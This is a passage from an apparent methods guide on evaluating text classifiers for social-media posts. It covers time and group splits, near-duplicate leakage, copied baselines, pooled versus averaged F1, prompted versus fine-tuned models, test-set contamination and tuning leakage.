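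The gap column supports this explanation. Adding the gap lowered scores by 2.6 and 3.6 points for the two sets that include the hashtags themselves, but changed the other five by at most 0.6 points. Much of the hashtags' remaining value must have come from the last weeks before the cut-off. The number of hashtags in a tweet, which doesn't depend on any particular event, kept its value.

Cross-validation on random folds also did not show how much accuracy could vary. For words plus hashtags, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.9 points across the random folds, compared with 14.6 points across the folds of the border split.

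The similarity split was supposed to be strict, but it gave scores of 85% to 90%. Karimi and colleagues think this is because tweets that are not about disasters have the fewest neighbours. These tweets therefore made up most of the test set, and a classifier could do well by labelling most tweets as not about disasters. They conclude that a similarity measure can interact with other features of the data in unexpected ways.

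They caution that a time split uses a single pair of training and test sets, so its score varies more than a cross-validation score and comes with no measure of uncertainty. With 658 test tweets, an accuracy near 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points even if the tweets are independent, and tweets about a handful of disasters are not independent. The fall from 92.8% to 80.1% is far too large to be sampling error alone, though part of it may come from a different mix of tweets in the final months. The ranking of the feature sets under the time split is much less certain.

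On the harder task of naming the type of disaster, words plus hashtags ranked first under all five splitting methods, but their accuracy fell from 92.7% to 74.5%. Testing on a random split can therefore correctly identify the best features but greatly overestimate their accuracy.

### How much accuracy falls on later posts

*It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) repeated this kind of comparison on four rumour datasets. It cites Søgaard and colleagues, among others, for the point that the choice of split affects scores. The table shows results for the language model BERT. A near-copy is a test post that differs from some training post by at most about 20 characters.

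| Dataset | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, time split | F1, random split | F1, time split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 23% | 2% | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 31% | 7% | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 16% | 3% | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo | 14% | 4% | 91.2 | 87.5 |

The two small Twitter datasets have about as many rumours as other posts, so BERT's scores under a time split were little better than chance. Their test sets had only 148 and 82 posts, but a drop of 35 points or more is well beyond the margin of error.

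Near-copies explain surprisingly little of the accuracy gap between the random and time splits. BERT was right on 352 of the 371 near-copies in the four random test sets. Without them, it was still right on 89% of the remaining Twitter 15 posts, compared with 57% under the time split. On PHEME the figures are 86% and 74%. Many of the remaining posts probably had training posts about the same rumour in different words, which no duplicate filter would catch.

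The way the data were collected may also have raised scores on random splits. In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts come from different periods, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the period. For these two datasets, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras had to sort each class by date separately and test on the last fifth of each.

Changing topics seem to matter more than the passage of time. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) reports that accuracy was also much lower than on random splits when models were trained on later posts and tested on earlier ones. On PHEME, whose posts belong to nine news events, BERT had an F1 of 70.7 when one whole event was held out at a time, close to its time-split score.

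These comparisons use different test posts for the random split and the time split. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, used the same test tweets for both. They fine-tuned ten language models only on older tweets, and again on an equally large random mix of older tweets and other tweets from the test period. Training only on older tweets lowered scores by an average of 4.5 accuracy points for hate speech and 0.8 F1 points for topics. It made no difference for sentiment, even though the test tweets were at least a year newer than the older tweets. Using models pretrained on unlabelled text that covered the test period didn't reliably help.

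The hate-speech gain may partly reflect differences other than date. The older tweets had a smaller share of hateful ones, and when Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both training sets the same share, the average relative gain from test-period tweets fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. They used the Waseem and Hovy data, in which two users wrote most of the hateful tweets. All the test tweets came from eleven days in March 2015, and many were about one television cooking show. The mixed training set therefore probably shared authors and a topic with the test tweets, as well as a date.

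Losses tend to grow with the time between the training and test data. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) divides datasets in four languages into four periods each. Classifiers in English, French and Danish lost more than 3% when trained on the first period and tested on the last, and less when the two periods were adjacent.

*A longitudinal study of topic classification on Twitter* used a stricter design, with ten topics and more than 800 million tweets from 2013 and 2014. The researchers labelled tweets by their hashtags, so a classifier could have scored well by memorising those hashtags. To prevent this, they sorted each topic's hashtags by date of first use, then used the early ones to label the training tweets and the late ones to label the test tweets. They also removed any test tweet that contained a training hashtag.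 Mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks on-topic tweets above the rest, fell by about 35% between day 50 and day 350 after training. The size of the fall is approximate because some topics had very few test hashtags, with only three for the Iran nuclear deal.

A classifier's performance on unseen hashtags also depends on its inputs. In *The Significance of User Characteristics for Reposting Prediction on X*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a given user would repost a given message. For hashtags absent from training, models that used only the message had an F1 of about 0.12, while models that used information about the users, with or without the message, scored over 0.70.

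Some tasks show little or no loss. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a study of economic policy uncertainty in newspapers, compares a random test set covering 1900 to 2012 with one covering only 2006 to 2012. The language model Longformer had an F1 of 76.7 on the random set and 77.1 on the later one, and Llama 3.1 had 77.5 and 77.2. The test sets contain different articles, which could hide a small loss, but a large one is unlikely.

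Nearly all these measurements concern models trained on labelled examples. If a language model works from written instructions alone, its original training text may still have included public test posts. Testing on posts written after that text was collected reduces this risk.

### Building a stricter split

Nobody can predict from the task alone how much a random split will flatter a classifier, so a team should measure it on its own data:

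1. *Remove duplicates*, before labelling if possible. Replace user names and links with placeholders and keep one copy of each text. If copies have conflicting labels, relabel them or drop them all. Then look for near-copies.
2. *Choose the unit to keep together.* If the classifier will meet new authors, put all posts by one author on the same side. If it will meet new events, do the same with events, and keep replies in one thread together if they quote or answer each other.
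3. *Choose the cut-off date and the gap* before looking at any scores. A cut-off that falls between events is better than one in the middle of an event.
4. *Check both parts.* Compare the share of each class, and count the authors and events in the test part.
5. *Split the training part in the same way for tuning.* Otherwise the team will choose settings that reward memorising.
6. *Run a random split as well*, with the same number of training posts, and report both scores.

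To identify near-copies, Mu and colleagues count the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other (the *Levenshtein distance*) and use a limit of 20. This is too loose for very short posts, since 20 changes can turn "Police are leaving now" into almost any other post of that length. A limit proportional to post length is safer. If the classifier must handle reposts in use, the team can keep the copies and put each cluster of copies on one side of the split. When a cluster includes posts by several authors, all of those authors' posts have to stay on that side too.

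Splitting by author requires author identifiers for every class. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, split 286,994 Reddit posts by user, with 70% of users for training. Class shares differed by only about two percentage points between the parts. But the control posts had no consistent user identifiers, so it is hard to guarantee that each control user's posts stayed in one part. Splitting by author probably changed little for the anxiety posts, since their 86,880 users wrote fewer than two each on average, but it matters far more when a few people wrote most of a class.

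Karimi and colleagues chose a 20-day gap because they assumed discussion of most events dies down within three weeks. A gap suits a classifier that has to recognise the start of a new event. If the forum will label new posts every week and retrain, its classifier will have been trained on posts from the beginning of most events, and a long gap would make the test harder than its actual task.

The advice on tuning comes from the Twitter topic study, where removing tweets with training hashtags from the tuning data raised mean average precision on later tweets by about 11%.

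For the last step, the team can copy the design of Ushio and Camacho-Collados. The team first trains the classifier on the oldest 700 posts and tests it on the newest 300. It then splits those 300 into four groups of 75 and tests on each group after training on 700 posts drawn at random from the other 925. Both scores come from the same 300 test posts and the same amount of training data, so the difference between them shows how much the classifier gains from training on posts from the same period as the test posts.

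### Intervals from whole authors or events

When posts come in groups, the team can adapt the bootstrap from the section on significance tests. If the test part covers ten events, the team draws ten events in each round instead of 300 single posts. It includes all the posts from each drawn event, and includes them twice if the event was drawn twice. The other steps stay the same. To get an interval for one classifier, the team calculates only that classifier's score in each round.

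Suppose each of the ten events has 30 test posts, and B labels 29, 28, 27, 26, 25, 24, 23, 21, 19 and 18 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 240 out of 300, or 80%. Treating the posts as independent gives a 95% half-width of 4.5 points, while resampling whole events gives about 7.3. Even the wider interval is slightly too narrow because there are only ten events. A t-interval from the ten event scores has a half-width of 8.9 points.

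The team would need posts about more events to narrow this interval, because labelling more posts about the same ten would hardly help. The method fails completely when there are very few groups. In the Waseem and Hovy data, for example, eight users wrote all the racist tweets and one of them wrote nearly all, so the result would depend almost entirely on how often the draw included that user.

A team can also repeat a group split twenty times, each time putting a random 30% of authors and all their posts in the test set. The corrected t-test then applies roughly, using the ratio of test authors to training authors instead of the ratio of test posts to training posts. It is less reliable if some authors write far more than others.

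### Several test periods

Karimi and colleagues would ideally use several large test sets from separate periods, all later than the training data. A team with 1,000 posts can approximate this by sorting them by date and dividing the newest 500 into five consecutive blocks of 100. The team trains on the oldest 500 posts and tests on the oldest block, then trains on the oldest 600 and tests on the next block, and so on. Each of the newest 500 posts is used for testing exactly once, and every classifier trains only on posts older than those it is tested on.

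Suppose A leads B by 3, 1, −1, 2 and 0 points in the five blocks. The mean lead is 1.0 point, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and an ordinary t-interval runs from about −1 to 3 points. This interval is somewhat too narrow, because the five training sets overlap and one long event can affect two neighbouring blocks. But it reflects changes from month to month, which twenty random splits average out.

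The team can measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date by training it once on the oldest 500 posts and testing it on all five blocks. If its scores decline while those of the retrained classifiers hold steady, regular retraining is worth the extra labelling. With 100 posts per block, the confidence interval for each score has a half-width of about 8 points, so only a steep decline would be visible.

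### When a random split is the right choice

Suppose a team wants to label all 20,000 posts in a forum's archive. They label 1,000 posts chosen at random, and a classifier labels the other 19,000. Anastasopoulos and Whitford similarly used their classifier on 26,402 further tweets by federal agencies.

A random split matches the task when a team labels a random sample of an archive and uses the classifier on the rest. The unlabelled posts come from the same authors, weeks and events as the labelled ones, and an archived post is about as likely as a test post to have a near-copy in the training data. A time split would measure a drop in performance that doesn't occur in this task, and removing duplicates from the labelled sample would hide the help that the classifier gets from near-copies in practice. For a given trained classifier, the ordinary confidence interval based on individual posts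 is also valid, because the test posts are a random sample of the archive. None of this holds if the team instead labelled the first 1,000 posts or those that matched a keyword search.

Keeping groups apart can be wrong for a similar reason. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series datasets, distinguishes between recognising a class in new subjects and recognising known subjects again. The first task needs a split by subject, and the second needs new recordings of the same subjects. A forum whose regular members write most of the posts partly faces the second task. Its team should test on later posts but keep the regulars in both the training and test sets, because the classifier will continue to see their posts.

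A random split is also reasonable when the stricter test gives about the same score, as it did for sentiment and for the newspaper articles. The team can then report the mean over twenty random splits, which is more precise than a single time split, alongside the time-split score.

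## Fixed splits, random splits and scores from different papers

Suppose the team never trains B. It copies B's mean accuracy of 80.0% over twenty random splits from another paper into a table, next to its own 81.0% for A. This is common. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, note that researchers rely more on citing each other's scores as methods become harder to reproduce.

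### What a copied baseline loses

Even in the best case, where both groups split the same 1,000 posts at the same ratio, their results can differ by chance. If each group tested the same 80%-accurate procedure on one random 70/30 split, the usual approximation for rho implies that their accuracies would differ by two points or more nearly half the time. With twenty splits each, their means would still differ by a point or more about one time in ten.

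The team also can't run the corrected t-test on A's lead, because its splits don't match the other paper's. If the other paper collected its own 1,000 posts, the two means are independent, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead extends about 3.7 points either way.

Averaging over more splits doesn't remove differences in procedure. A paper that splits 90/10 gives B 900 training posts instead of 700, and another may delete retweets first. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a collection of seven tweet-classification tasks, includes, for example, a task from an earlier competition, predicting a tweet's emoji. Barbieri and colleagues kept the competition's test tweets, but Twitter's rules let them release only 50,000 tweets for training and tuning, about a tenth of what the competitors had. Their best model averaged a macro-F1 of 31.4, while the competition's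 winner had reached 36.0. They attribute the low scores to the smaller training set and warn that the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Two taggers for tweets

In July 2013 Brendan O'Connor, posting as brendano, compared his group's part-of-speech tagger for tweets with another group's. Both groups had used the same 15,185-word collection. His group had cross-validated its tagger on the whole collection and reported 90.0% accuracy, with a 95% margin of error of 0.5 points. The other group had tested on a single held-out 15% and reported 88.7%, with a margin of 1.3 points.

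O'Connor ran an unpaired t-test and got p = 0.034. That was a one-sided test of whether his group's tagger was better, and the usual two-sided value is 0.068. Both margins are also calculated as if every word were an independent observation. Words in one tweet share an author, a topic and a style of spelling, so a tagger's mistakes tend to cluster in the same tweets. With 19 words per tweet and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the margins would grow to 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the two-sided p-value to about 0.19.

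A day later O'Connor dropped the question. His group had retrained its tagger on the other group's training set and scored 90.4% on that group's test set. That one run was more informative than any statistical adjustment to the copied scores. He also complained that the collection was becoming tainted by tuning and that the field needed newly labelled tweets.

### The case against a single fixed split

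If everyone used one fixed split, all scores would come from the same test examples. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined word tagging in Wall Street Journal articles, where using one fixed split had been the custom for almost two decades. They collected nine taggers whose developers had each reported the best score on the standard split at publication, and got six of them to run.

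The published ranking held on the standard split, and every difference was significant under McNemar's test. Gorman and Bedrick then retrained all six taggers on twenty random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They repeated this on a smaller version of the corpus that a single expert had relabelled. The table shows the number of splits, out of twenty, on which each newer tagger was significantly better than its predecessor, after correcting for running twenty tests.

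| Older and newer tagger | Original labels | Relabelled corpus |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 20 | 20 |

Most of the published improvements held up on random splits. The exception is the Stanford tagger, whose lead over LAPOS on the standard split was only 0.13 percentage points. Its lead was significant on only 1 of the 20 random splits, but that count understates the lead because the correction lowers the threshold for each split from 0.05 to 0.0025. Stanford still had the higher accuracy on 18 of the 20 splits with the original labels. The stricter threshold can't explain why it was behind on 14 of the 20 splits of the relabelled corpus.

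Gorman and Bedrick think that fixed splits encourage gradual overfitting. Researchers seldom publish a tagger unless it beats the best score so far on the standard test set, and some taggers do so only because they happen to suit those particular sentences. The problem is worst when scores are close to the maximum and real improvements are small.

Random splits make it harder to benefit from the quirks of one test set. But they can't remove the effects of years of tuning on the same corpus, because earlier researchers have already worked with every sentence in a random test set.

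*Using the Distribution of Performance for Studying Statistical NLP Systems and Corpora* had already proposed reporting a whole distribution of scores in 2001, using resampled training data. How much the split matters also depends on the software. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) trained three name-finding tools on ten random splits. Scores varied by 1 to 1.5% for two of the tools and by 4.2% for the third.

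### The reply that random splits are optimistic too

In *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) answered that random splits, like fixed splits, overestimate performance. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on several kinds of split with scores on new samples from similar sources. The new sample for the tagging task was text from the Xinhua news agency, and for emoji prediction it was tweets from the day after the rest of the data ended.

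The table gives their results for six tasks as the share of a simple baseline's error that the model removed, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. The baseline guesses at random, except on the headline task, where it copies the article's first sentence. The adversarial splits test on a cluster of similar examples chosen to be far from the training data.

| Task | Fixed | Random | Longest sentences as test | Adversarial | New sample |
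|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Spotting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emoji | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News genre | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all six tasks. They were also too optimistic on the seventh, estimating translation quality, where the average error was 0.63 on random splits and 0.77 on the new sample. The gap is very large for the two tasks about words in sentences and small for the only task that uses tweets. With two equally common emoji classes, 0.125 and 0.091 correspond to accuracies of about 56% and 55%.

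The ranking of two models can also change. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their tagger, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but its score on the Xinhua text rose from 0.927 to 0.930.

They conclude that benchmarks should ideally have several independently collected test sets, or several deliberately biased splits where that is impossible. Scores on the biased splits were closer on average to scores on new samples, but even the adversarial splits gave scores that were too high on four of the seven tasks and too low on the other three. *Splytters* (2026) describes a Python library with 31 ways of splitting data and reports that, on a toy dataset, one classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. A team with a single dataset can't tell which of those five scores is closest to the one the classifier would get on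 next month's posts.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gorman and Bedrick show that a small lead on one fixed test set may not hold on other sentences from the same corpus, while Søgaard and colleagues show that a score within one corpus may not hold for text from elsewhere. Because Xinhua and the Wall Street Journal are different sources, part of the drop in tagging scores comes from a change of population, which a random split is not designed to measure. Gorman and Bedrick also got slightly higher scores on their random splits than on the standard one. They suggest this happens because random splits put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, for example, one training article contains the word "asbestos" fifteen times, while the test set contains it once.

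Later work hasn't settled which kind of split is best. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a speech-recognition study in which random splits gave a more comprehensive picture of a model than adversarial ones. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

### What fixed splits offer, and how tweet benchmarks use them

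A fixed split needs only one training run per model, which matters when training takes a lot of computing. Gorman and Bedrick needed substantial computing resources to retrain the newest of their six taggers twenty times. A fixed split can also preserve a deliberate separation between the training and test data. In TweetEval's hate-speech task, the original organisers collected the training and test tweets in different periods. One model scored 77.8 on validation tweets, which came from the training period, but only 52.3 on the test tweets. Pooling and reshuffling the tweets would mix the two periods and hide this drop.

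TweetEval kept the original competition's split for most of its seven tasks and drew a random validation set from the training tweets where none existed. It also fixes the metric for each task. The test sets range from 50,000 tweets for emoji to 169 for opinions on climate change. The offensive-language test set has 860 tweets. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of them, the set is too small to reliably detect a lead of less than about three accuracy points, however many papers use it.

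Its successor is Antypas, Ushio and colleagues (2023), in *SuperTweetEval*, which combines twelve datasets. They kept nine existing splits and created new ones for hate speech, tweet similarity and emoji. Tasks with similar names in the two collections are not interchangeable:

| | TweetEval | SuperTweetEval |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: labels | 2 | 8 |
| Hate speech: training / test tweets | 9,000 / 2,970 | 5,019 / 1,433 |
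| Emotion: labels | 4, one per tweet | 11, several per tweet |
| Emotion: training / test tweets | 3,257 / 1,421 | 6,838 / 3,259 |

Researchers still build on both collections. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) draws eight datasets from them. The hate-speech scores in the two collections are based on different tweets, labels and metrics, so a table that lists them side by side is not comparing like with like.

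### Publishing the splits and the predictions

A team can keep the advantages of twenty random splits and still let others make paired comparisons by publishing two files. The first has one row per post, with a permanent identifier and twenty columns that show whether the post was in the training or test part of each split. The second has one row per test prediction, with the split number, the post's identifier, the human label and the predicted label. With 300 test posts per split, that is 6,000 rows per classifier.

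A later group with a new classifier E can then train E on the same twenty splits, subtract A's published score from E's on each split and run the corrected t-test, all without installing A's code. The group can also see which posts A and E disagree on, or compare them on a metric that the first team didn't report.

Once others reuse the files, the twenty splits work like a fixed split, and later researchers can overfit to them. A lucky fit is less likely than with a single test set of 300 posts, because a classifier would have to suit nearly all 1,000. For an important claim, the later group can also draw twenty new splits and retrain both classifiers.

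Publishing only the random seed is not enough to reproduce a split. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the software turns into positions in a list. If the second group sorts its posts by date and the first sorted them by identifier, position 17 holds a different post. A different library version or shuffling function can also change the result. If one post is missing, the same seed may produce a split no closer to the original than any other random split.

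*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) uses TweetEval's published test sets but cuts the larger ones down to 500 tweets with "a fixed seed of 42". The seed alone doesn't identify those tweets. If two groups each drew 500 tweets at random from the 11,906 in the sentiment test set, they would share only about 21.

### When posts disappear

Index files only help if later researchers can still get the posts. Twitter's rules long allowed people to share large datasets only as lists of tweet identifiers, so others had to download the tweets again. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) tried in May 2016 to re-download 147 million tweets he had collected about 30 events between 2012 and 2016. He found that 81.4% were still available, though for some older events less than 70% were. He also cites two competitions in which participants could not retrieve about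 a tenth of the tweets.

Zubiaga found no significant difference in word use between the original and the surviving tweets, and calls the surviving text largely representative. This is reassuring for studies of news events, but a non-significant test doesn't prove that nothing changed. The finding is also weak evidence about hate speech or misinformation, which platforms remove on purpose.

Selective deletion can change a score even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are misinformation, and a classifier finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. Its F1 on misinformation is 0.74. If half of the misinformation posts are then deleted, but only 11% of the others, the same classifier finds 70 of the remaining 100 misinformation posts and wrongly flags about 36 of the other 712, so its F1 falls to 0.68. If a later paper tested a new classifier on the remaining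 posts but copied the old score of 0.74 for comparison, the new classifier would be at a six-point disadvantage.

Published predictions solve this problem for the test set, because the later group can rescore the old classifier on only the posts that remain. Competition organisers do something similar when they score every participant on the tweets still available at the end. The training set is harder to fix. The old classifier learned from posts that no longer exist, so a fair comparison of learning procedures requires retraining it on the remaining ones.

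### Averaged F1 and pooled F1

Two groups with the same splits and predictions can report different F1 scores if one averages the F1 from each split and the other totals the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all splits and calculates F1 once. Forman and Scholz give an example from four-fold cross-validation on 1,504 documents, of which only 15 belong to the class of interest.

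| Fold | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 38% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 14 | 19 | 1 | 58% |

The average of the four F1 scores is 69%, but the pooled F1 is 58%. Averaging precision and recall first and then combining them gives 73%. All three scores come from the same predictions, and the 15-point gap between the highest and lowest is larger than most improvements that papers report.

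Folds in which a classifier flags nothing cause more trouble, because precision is then 0 divided by 0. Some software scores such a fold as zero, and some skips it. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, the average F1 is 67% if the fold is scored as zero and 89% if it is skipped, while the pooled F1 is 77%.

In a simulation of a million rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, using a classifier whose true F1 was known, only the F1 computed from the pooled results of all ten folds was almost exactly right on average. The other ways of combining the folds were noticeably off when the positive class was rare, but the differences mostly vanished when it made up a quarter of the data. Accuracy doesn't have this problem when the test folds are equally large, because averaging and pooling then give the same result.

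With twenty random splits, pooling the predictions gives a better estimate of F1 on a rare class than averaging the F1 scores from each split. But the pooled counts include the same posts more than once, so they can't be used to calculate a confidence interval, and the corrected t-test still needs the F1 differences from the separate splits. A paper should therefore state whether its F1 is pooled or averaged, and readers can calculate the other from the file of predictions.

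### Comparing a trained classifier with a prompted model

A prompted language model works from written instructions alone, so a team can test it on all 1,000 posts. But comparing this score with A's mean over twenty splits would again discard the pairing.

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) classified 900 Reddit comments by whether the writer believed a false claim, corrected it or did neither. They fine-tuned two small models with five-fold cross-validation and scored seven prompted models on the same folds, so the scores stayed paired. RoBERTa, one of the fine-tuned models, had a macro-F1 of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across folds. With one general set of labels, the best prompted model was Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

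Haiku's labels never change, so its scores vary only because each fold contains different comments. RoBERTa's scores vary for that reason and also because each fold has a newly trained classifier. Haiku's smaller standard deviation therefore doesn't show that it is the more reliable choice.

Lee and colleagues tested for significance with a permutation test on all 900 predictions, which estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if the two models' labels were interchangeable. Seven of their seventeen main comparisons were significant after correction. They also ran signed-rank tests on the five folds, but five are too few for that test to reach significance. Like McNemar's test, the permutation test does not account for how much RoBERTa's predictions would change if it were trained on different comments.

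The wording of the prompt matters about as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.42 with the general labels and 0.57 with labels written for each of the three topics (0.65, 0.52 and 0.54). That reduces RoBERTa's lead to about five points, though the two averages are calculated slightly differently. But Lee and colleagues wrote the topic-specific labels after studying the annotated comments, which were also the test comments, so Sonnet's higher score may be too optimistic.

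A team can avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. Set aside about fifty labelled posts for writing the prompt, and never test on them. The trained classifier can use them for training on every split.
2. Fix the prompt and the exact model version, then label all the other posts once and save the answers.
3. On each of the twenty splits, score the saved answers on the same test posts as the trained classifier, and apply the corrected t-test to the differences.
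4. Decide beforehand how to count refusals. Sonnet refused to label five of the 900 comments, and Lee and colleagues passed those to an older version. Dropping such posts for one model only would break the pairing.

The result also depends on how many labels the trained classifier gets. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) examines how many labelled examples a trained classifier needs to outperform a model used without training. The team can do the same by repeating its twenty splits with 100, 300 and 700 training posts. If the trained classifier scores higher only with 700, a group that can label only 200 posts should choose the prompted model.

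Recent comparisons don't support a general rule about whether fine-tuned or prompted models score higher. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which classifies terrorist attacks, the weakest fine-tuned model was 72.9% accurate on a sample of 2,000 events, and the best prompted model was 65.9% accurate. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most prompted models on genre and topic. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), GPT-5.2 without examples was the best model at judging sociability but did comparatively poorly on competence. Prompted models also improve quickly, so their scores go out of date sooner than most when copied from earlier papers.

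### When the model has already seen the test posts

Antypas and colleagues warned in 2023 that ChatGPT might have been trained on their test sets, and they left its results out when they highlighted the best scores. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that developers struggle to prevent this because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets.

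Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoreEval*, measured how much test-set leakage can inflate scores on three TweetEval tasks. They fine-tuned eight open models on the training tweets, then again on the training tweets plus the labelled test tweets. Adding the labelled test tweets raised macro-F1 by an average of about 6 points for emotion, 9 for irony and 8 for stance. Adding only their text changed scores by less than a point. The effect may be smaller in ordinary pretraining, where exposure is much less concentrated and a test set might appear only once among trillions of words.

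These results suggest that a team's own unpublished labels are much safer than a public benchmark, even if the posts themselves have been online for years. Publishing text and labels together is therefore risky. A team can share the post identifiers and splits openly and keep the labels and predictions in a password-protected archive, where web crawlers are less likely to collect them.

It is hard to find out whether a model has seen an existing benchmark's test set. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that the developers of closed models don't disclose their training data, and that statistical signs of memorised text can be weak in modern models. A benchmark's release date gives a rough indication, as *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites evidence that models do surprisingly well on datasets released before their training data was collected. A team can also label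 a few hundred posts written after the model's release and test both the prompted model and the trained classifier on them. If the prompted model's lead on the old benchmark disappears on the new posts while the trained classifier's score holds steady, leaked labels are a likely explanation.

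## Running and reporting the evaluation, step by step

Suppose the team restarts its comparison of A and B, this time with a plan. It has 1,000 labelled forum posts and wants a classifier to label the rest of the forum's archive.

### The protocol

1. *Write down the question.* The team wants to know which learning procedure is more accurate on posts from this archive, and decides that a lead of less than one point wouldn't matter. It writes this down, with a date, before training anything. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which re-tests published gains from combining language models with graph data, followed a protocol fixed before the pilot runs. The researchers logged later changes with dates, including two reporting rules they added after seeing interim results, so readers can judge those choices separately.
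2. *Set aside a final test set if there are enough posts.* This set should resemble the data the classifier will meet in use as closely as possible, as *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends. With 5,000 posts, the team could lock away 1,000. With only 1,000, a locked set of 200 would measure accuracy to within about 5.5 points either way, so the team does better to use every post in repeated splits and label a few hundred more later as a check.
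3. *Choose the split rule.* Stratified random splits suit an archive. A classifier for future posts or new authors needs a time or group split.
4. *Draw the splits once and save them* as lists of post identifiers. *Big Claims, Small Margins* had to leave out one task because nobody could recover its split from the released code.
5. *Tune inside each training part only*, with the same effort for A and B.
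6. *Train every classifier on the same splits*, with a new training seed each time. Include something simple, such as logistic regression on word counts, to show how much the complicated methods add.
7. *Save the predicted label of every test post.* The team can then calculate macro-F1, pooled F1 or the disagreement rate later without retraining.
8. *Calculate the lead and its interval* with the corrected resampled t-test.
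9. *Report the result* even if the interval includes zero.

### Tuning on the test posts

Suppose A has ten equally good settings, and any two of them disagree on 10% of posts. If the team tries all ten on each test part of 300 posts and keeps the best score, luck adds about 2.0 points to A's score. This happens on every split, so averaging over twenty splits doesn't remove it. If the team instead picks the setting with the highest mean over all twenty splits, luck still adds about 1.1 points, which is more than A's lead over B.

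To avoid this, the team does the following on each split:

1. Cut the 700 training posts into five parts of 140.
2. For each of the ten settings, train on four parts and score on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each part is scored once, and average the scores.
3. Train A with the best setting on all 700 posts.
4. Label the 300 test posts once and save the labels.

This takes 51 training runs per split, or 1,020 for twenty splits, which requires little compute for logistic regression but a lot for a large language model. Different splits may end up with different settings, which is fine because tuning is part of the learning procedure. The winning setting's score in step 2 is too high, but the team never reports it. As Eve and colleagues point out, a procedure that overfits its validation data will choose worse settings, and its test score should reflect that.

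The same rule applies to every choice that uses labels. Researchers also leak information when they stop training at the point with the best test score, or use all 1,000 posts to choose the words that best separate the classes.

Published papers often describe their data splits unclearly. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025) builds on two earlier papers that split the same kind of data 80/20. One doesn't mention a validation set, and the other doesn't make clear whether its validation examples came from the 80% or were the test examples. If they were the test examples, that paper's scores are too high by an unknown amount.

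Posts used for tuning also count as labelled data, so a classifier trained on 200 posts and tuned on another 500 has used 700. Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, repeated experiments on languages with little data, with and without a separate labelled set for deciding when to stop training. Accuracy differed by up to 1.4 points on average across languages, and by as much as 18 points in some cases.

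### Unequal tuning

Clean test parts don't make the comparison fair if the team tunes A carefully and runs B with its default settings. If the true accuracies of a procedure's settings vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten settings is about 1.5 points better than a typical one. Two equally good procedures could differ by that much just because the team tuned only one of them.

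Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, since they know it best and want it to win. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore tells them to apply the same tuning procedure to the baselines. Trying the same number of settings for each method is reasonable when A and B take about the same time to train. If A takes a hundred times longer, giving each method the same total computing time may be fairer. Researchers should report which rule they used.

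### Worn-out development sets

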